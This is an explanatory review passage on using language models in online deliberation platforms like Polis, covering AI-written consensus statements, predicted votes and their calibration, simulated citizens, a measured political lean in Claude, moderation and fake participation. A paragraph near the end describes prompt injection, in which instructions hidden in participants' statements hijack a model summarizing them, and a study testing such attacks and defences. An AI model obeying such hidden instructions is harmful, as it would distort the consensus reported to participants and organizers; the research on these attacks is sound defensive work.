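A system can also avoid blandness by writing several statements instead of one that everyone must agree on. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a process that produces a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The process looks for a statement that would get the highest possible ratings from a group of 20, assigns it to them, and repeats the search among the remaining 80.

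The aim is a guarantee called balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, the guarantee fails if a group of at least n/k people would all rate some other possible statement at or above a certain level, but each was assigned a statement they rate below that level. Fish and colleagues prove that their process meets this guarantee if the language model perfectly predicts ratings and writes the best available statement. Real models only approximate this, so the researchers tested the result on people.

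Fish and colleagues collected opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents, and their process condensed these into five statements. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers then matched each person to one statement, forming five equal groups. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The researchers required each statement to express a whole viewpoint, because counting people as represented by scattered points of agreement would have produced vague, inoffensive statements.

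This guarantee depends on the length of the list, whereas group-informed consensus depends on which opinion groups the software finds. In a conversation of 1,000 people, 50 wheelchair users with a shared view would have a guaranteed claim only if the list had at least 20 statements. Unlike bridging, the process describes the range of opinion and leaves people to work out what its parts have in common.

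Nobody seems to have published a test in which participants in a live Polis conversation voted on AI-written statements. A vTaiwan workshop on AI regulation in December 2024 came fairly close. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), ChatGPT described the opinion groups from an earlier Polis vote, and organizers used the description to explain their choice of topics. Participants then discussed the five statements that had been most divisive online. Average opinion on one of them, that governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes, rose from −0.17 to 0.69. But those statements had been gathered through Polis, so the change is little evidence of how people would respond to statements written by a model.

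### How many, how often and under whose name

Small and colleagues left open what share of a conversation a model may write, who decides when it adds a statement, whether Polis should show its statements as often as participants' statements, and how to measure its influence. They also warned that AI-written statements must not bring back majority rule at the expense of smaller opinion groups.

Polis's existing routing formula makes the share of AI-written statements a more urgent question. Because the formula favors popular statements, a bland AI statement that 90% of voters accept would be shown about four times as often as a resident's proposal that 45% accept, other things being equal. The formula also gives a new statement 81 times the weight of an otherwise identical one with many votes, and a model can produce new statements endlessly. The developers suggested having a model write seed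 statements too, based on social media and archives of debates. This could reduce the organizer's control over how a conversation begins, but the first participants might see almost nothing written by a person.

The paper argues that participants should know they may be reading AI text, which the terms of service of many models also require. But knowing that a model wrote a statement would probably change how people vote on it. The paper therefore suggests that Polis could either announce at the start that some statements come from AI and identify them only when the conversation ends, or reveal each statement's author immediately after the participant votes on it.

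Either option would keep the label from affecting the vote at first. But with immediate disclosure, people might soon learn to recognize the style, and Connor suggests that generic wording could become a sign of AI authorship. It is also somewhat misleading for a model to write "our community" where readers expect to hear from neighbors. The paper does not discuss whether people could change their vote after learning who wrote a statement.

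Disclosing that AI wrote a statement may do less harm than the developers feared. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the group statements and still endorsed them, although they had already agreed to take part. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it. The survey covered the idea of AI assistance without showing respondents any actual results.

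### Rewording what people write

A model could also suggest edits to participants' own statements. Small and colleagues considered edits that would fix grammar, clarify a point or make a statement more appealing to another opinion group. They tried the last of these, but the results were poor, so they left them out of the paper.

Their main worry was that editing could erase the way people speak. Polis is supposed to collect views in participants' own words. A model that steers everyone towards the phrasing most likely to win approval could produce an artificial consensus and make some communities sound less like themselves. They thought the safest help was to suggest splitting a statement that contains several ideas.

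Later research partly supports both the hope and the worry. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested rewordings, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither side's policy positions changed. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), in which people wrote about political proposals with help from three AI models, concludes that such help distorts how readers see the writers and what they think. This distortion matters more in Polis than in a chat because hundreds of strangers may vote on a statement without being able to ask its author what it means.

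Keeping statements in their original wording also excludes people. Sharoff argues that official forums favor people who have mastered formal language, and cites a project developing simplification tools, which found that 92% to 96% of sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. Polis could show a plain version next to the original statement, but then it would be unclear which wording people had voted on.

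## Predicted votes, model bias and AI moderation

### Filling in the empty cells

A large Polis conversation can collect thousands of statements, but most participants vote on fewer than 100, so more than 90% of the vote matrix may be empty. In the 2018 Bowling Green conversation, 88% of the cells were empty. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations. In the open-ended ones, where organizers keep admitting new statements, the median participant voted on 15% of the available statements.

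The gaps are not random. People who come early miss statements that others add later, and only about 8.5% are known to return for a second session. Some opinion groups also vote more than others, which gives them more weight in the overall totals.

When Polis draws the map, it fills in missing votes with each statement's average vote. Small and colleagues thought that a language model could predict each person's missing votes better. At any given moment, Polis gives everyone the same relative chance of seeing a statement, because otherwise one group might see it more often and skew its total. If predicted votes corrected the totals, Polis could instead choose statements for each person, such as those whose predicted votes are least certain.

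The test used a model with 170 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and no further training as an assistant. The model received up to 30 of a participant's latest votes, with the text of each statement, and estimated the probability that the person would agree with the next statement. The prompt allowed only agree and disagree, so the test did not cover passes. The probabilities were close to perfectly calibrated, and most predictions had a confidence of at least 90%.

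### Why calibration does not protect minorities

A model is calibrated if about 90% of the votes to which it gives a 90% chance of agreement turn out to be agreements, and likewise for every other percentage. Its probabilities then add up to roughly the right totals, but they may still be wrong about particular people. If 70% of all votes are agreements, a model that gives every vote a 70% chance of agreement is perfectly calibrated, even though its predictions don't distinguish one person from another.

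The model in the test did better than that, since it was often confident and still calibrated. But Small and colleagues did not report how often it was right, compare it with a simpler method or check its calibration for each opinion group. The last omission matters most. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 people a 90% chance of agreeing with a statement:

| | People | Predicted agreements | Actual agreements |
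|---|---|---|---|
| Typical voters | 900 | 810 (90%) | 837 (93%) |
| Atypical voters | 100 | 90 (90%) | 63 (63%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

The errors cancel in the total but not in group-informed consensus. If the two sets of voters are Polis's opinion groups, the statement scores 0.58 with the actual votes and 0.80 with the predicted ones, because the predicted votes leave out most of the smaller group's reluctance.

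Small and colleagues warned that the model might systematically misrepresent people whose views do not fit the usual ideological patterns. They suggested showing raw and predicted tallies side by side, adding error margins, and reporting predictions only where the model's confidence is high.

Filtering predictions by confidence would not help in the example, because the model is 90% sure about the atypical voters too. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a language model predicted crowd workers' answers on a seven-point scale with an average error of 1.22 points. Keeping only the confident predictions cut the error to 0.97 but discarded about half of all predictions. Error margins are even harder to provide, and *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) lists them as an open problem for any total that includes predicted votes. Showing the raw tally is easy and at least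 lets readers see how many people really voted.

The most relevant later test is in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026). Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues hid some of the votes in 14 consultations, seven of them from Polis, and had several methods predict them. They then checked whether filling in the predictions gave each statement a plausible approval rate, meaning one within the margin of error around the real votes. Accuracy on individual votes was almost unrelated to whether the approval rates were plausible (R² = 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). No method produced plausible rates for 95% of the statements in any consultation.

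Three consultations had data on participants' backgrounds. In these, even the best method misjudged approval by about 22 percentage points on average for whichever group its predictions distorted most on each statement. Small samples probably explain some of this error, since one wrong prediction changes the approval rate a lot in a group with few test votes.

These results are a good reason not to rely on accuracy alone, but they are weak evidence about today's best language models. Lequeu and colleagues prompted only one language model to predict votes, the small open model Qwen3-8B, and ran it on just three consultations, none from Polis. The largest consultation would have needed 250 million predictions. Even so, some platforms already use language models to predict votes. Remesh, which the United Nations has used in peace-building, combines voting patterns with a language model's representation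 of each statement to fill in missing votes.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, found more favorable evidence. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from the two main candidates' programmes. Six language models, further trained on these choices, generally predicted new ones better than a rule that people always prefer their own side's policies. Adding predictions to a random sample also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. That improvement applies to the group as a whole, where errors about minorities can cancel out.

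### Simulated citizens

Small and colleagues accepted predictions that fill gaps for people who have taken part, but rejected replacing participants with simulations "as invalid on both ethical and performance grounds". They feared that this would amplify existing biases, deprive people of what they gain from deliberating, and destroy trust in the process. They did allow simulated conversations for testing software and training facilitators, as long as nobody treated the results as public opinion.

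Supporters of simulation point out that real deliberation is slow and expensive. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes simulated debates as a cheap way to explore arguments before involving real participants. Gudiño-Rosero proposes giving each citizen a "digital twin", a model of their preferences that could help assess far more proposals than anyone has time to read. People could then take positions on individual policies instead of choosing between whole party programmes.

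*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes an encouraging early experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real respondents to an American election survey. The model's answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), researchers have since found that simulated answers can match those of whole populations well but can fail to reproduce individuals' answers and the spread of opinion.

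*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found failures for whole populations as well. The researchers created 640 fictional Koreans with varied backgrounds and had GPT-6-sol answer eight policy questions as each of them. Simulated support within demographic groups differed from national survey results by 29 percentage points on average. For instance, all the simulated citizens preferred flexible working to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. The researchers also made 110 comparisons in which the surveys showed one group more favorable than another. The simulation got the direction right in 49 of these and reversed it in 51. None of the five other models got more than half right either.

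The simulated citizens' answers were also more alike than real people's. With the original questionnaires, two simulated citizens of the same sex, age bracket, education level and region chose the same two options in 46% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people with matching profiles.

Jang and colleagues then had the simulated citizens discuss in groups of six for three rounds. The citizens gave reasons, replied to each other and often changed sides. But with five of the six models, opinion ended up nearly the same when each citizen could see only its own earlier contributions, so most of the change in opinion did not depend on seeing the others' contributions.

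The hardest test was a real case. In 2017 South Korea asked a citizens' panel whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated participants from real survey records, matched to the panel's starting opinions, sex and age, and ran them on six models. The figures are the share in favor of resuming, among those who took a side:

| | Real panel | Range across six models |
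|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57% | 29% to 89% |
| After reading the arguments | 59% | 34% to 63% |
| After deliberation | 59% | 31% to 49% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel recommended resuming it. All six models correctly named the real outcome when asked directly, so they did not lack the information.

The simulated discussion was much more limited than the real three-day session, which had experts and moderators, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. But the mismatch existed before any discussion began. Each simulated participant was based on only five facts, such as age and party. Thirty votes in the same conversation give a model much more information, so the failure is stronger evidence against simulating citizens than against predicting votes.

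Other studies have also found that simulated opinions differ from people's. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents argued as respectfully and thoroughly as people do, but started with about a third as much diversity of views. Their views then moved further apart during discussion, whereas people's usually move closer together. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), people and simulated people received the same balanced information. All five leading models failed to match how people's opinions changed, mainly on subjects tied to identity. Average accuracy can also hide larger errors for some groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulated opinion was much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

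Better models may fix some of these problems, but the ethical objection does not depend on how good the models are. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and not just for the decisions they produce, so language models should not automate them. They would keep the models out of formal decisions but use them to strengthen public debate. Jang and colleagues suggest a similar role, using simulations to find arguments for real people to consider, though they could not check whether these match the arguments people actually hold.

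### Which opinion group Claude sided with

A model that helps to run a conversation may favor one side of it. To measure this, Small and colleagues had Claude vote on every Bowling Green statement and recorded the probability it gave to agree, disagree and pass. They then compared these probabilities with each opinion group's votes:

similarity = 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance

The distance measures how different two sets of probabilities are. To calculate it, one averages the two sets, measures how far each lies from that average, and takes the square root of the mean of the two results. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap. Suppose that Claude's probabilities for a statement are 70% agree, 20% disagree and 10% pass:

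| | Agree | Disagree | Pass | Similarity to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.88 |
| Group 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.63 |

Across the real statements, Claude's votes differed from both groups' but were closer to those of Group 0, the more socially progressive one (P = 0.000186). A difference this large would rarely arise by chance if Claude were equally close to both. The P-value does not measure the size of the lean, and it probably overstates the certainty because many statements overlap and so are not independent tests. Claude also passed less often than Group 0 did, although a model with no experience of living in Bowling Green might be expected to pass often. The prompt may have discouraged passing by making Claude begin its answer as if it had to choose an option.

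The result is a reason to check Claude's work as a facilitator, but it is not evidence that the work would be slanted. Giving an opinion and describing other people's opinions are different tasks, and human facilitators have political views too. A more direct test would be to ask members of both groups to rate how fairly Claude had described them.

Newer tests find a similar lean, although they use election questionnaires instead of Polis votes. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found a stronger left-wing lean in larger models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) placed 66 models to the left of the centre of the Swiss parliament on a questionnaire of abstract statements. But when nine models received the official booklets for 48 real referendums and had to vote, their votes were centrist. The share of answers that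 stayed the same across languages ranged from 50% to 98%, depending on the model.

A lean measured in one setting may therefore not carry over to another, so organizers would do better to repeat the measurement in each conversation, which should be inexpensive. If a commercial model's probabilities are not available, organizers can ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer.

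### Moderation and near-duplicates

Polis's developers used to advise moderators to remove abusive, off-topic and duplicate statements. Working on the 2023 paper changed their minds, and they now favor removing only abuse. Off-topic statements are rare, and participants can pass on them. Duplicates are common, but there is no clear line between a repeat and a new point, so moderators apply the rule inconsistently and their own biases can affect the results.

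Small differences in wording can also change how people vote. A moderator who keeps only one of two similar statements will probably keep the one that sounds more natural to them. Small and colleagues expected this to harm marginalized communities most, because their phrasing may be less familiar to moderators. They based this expectation on their experience with Polis and on research into framing, and did not measure the effect.

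In Gelauff's data, moderators rejected about 45% of the 37,000 statements that participants submitted across 112 conversations. A few large conversations account for much of this, and the typical rate was 14% to 30%, depending on the kind of conversation. Participants are not told whether their statements were accepted or rejected.

Some statements received votes before moderators removed them. These statements drew more passes than similar ones that stayed, but not significantly more disagreement, which suggests that moderators mostly removed unclear or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones. The comparison cannot include statements that moderators rejected before anyone voted, and it does not show whose wording moderators rejected.

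Organizers also appear to reword some participants' statements. They cannot edit a statement, so to change one they have to reject it and submit a new version. Of the statements organizers added partway through a conversation, 9.8% closely resembled one a participant had already written, while only 0.2% resembled one a participant wrote later. This difference is what one would expect if organizers sometimes reworded participants' ideas, though Gelauff cannot confirm that any particular pair was a replacement.

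If every duplicate is kept, people may see the same idea repeatedly and leave before they reach others. Small and colleagues wanted statement routing to space out similar statements. The software would first have to recognize them, but the researchers found that the numerical representations of a statement and its opposite were almost identical. A filter that relied on these representations alone could therefore treat an objection to a proposal as a duplicate of it. The researchers suggested adding vote data or a language model's judgment to tell the two apart. Gelauff found that a bug had switched off the usual weighting in statement routing from March 2025 to July 2026.

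To handle abuse, they proposed a compromise between approving every statement in advance, which delays new ideas, and removing bad ones afterwards, which exposes people to them. A language model would hold back only statements that might be hateful until a person reviewed them, and the rest would appear immediately. They did not test this. If the model misclassified dialect or blunt language as abuse, it would delay statements from the speakers the new policy is meant to protect, so organizers would need to check whose statements are held.

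### Automated participation

Outsiders could also use AI to submit statements or votes. Polis is easy to join and does little to verify who is taking part. Organizers can require people to log in, but by default the software identifies each participant by a browser cookie, so someone who clears it can count as a new person. This weakness predates language models, which mainly make it easier to produce many statements that look as if different people wrote them.

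A subject gains influence over the map when many statements address it, and Small and colleagues warned that people could exploit this to entrench divisive issues and suppress new ones. Besides inflating totals, fake accounts could also distort group-informed consensus. If the software treated a bloc of them as an opinion group, the bloc would gain the near-veto meant to protect real minorities.

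How often this happens is unclear. Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations because of "vote-integrity concerns" but does not explain what they were. Polis's exported data do not record whether a person had help from AI, so a well-written automated statement would look like any other.

Using a language model to read the statements also creates a risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in ordinary text. The 2023 paper mentions this only in a list of known problems. Gudiño-Rosero has since tested such attacks on AI-written consensus statements, using data from a British deliberation experiment. The tests covered how the attacks' success varied with the balance of opinion and the style of argument, as well as defences that included detecting suspicious text. According to the chapter's title, reasoning makes such systems more robust.

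Prompt-injection defences do not stop people from voting more than once. Gelauff recommends that organizers consider a more robust login, mainly to track participants and contact them again. Such a login would also make repeat voting harder, but it could deter people who distrust the authorities or do not want their names attached to their opinions.
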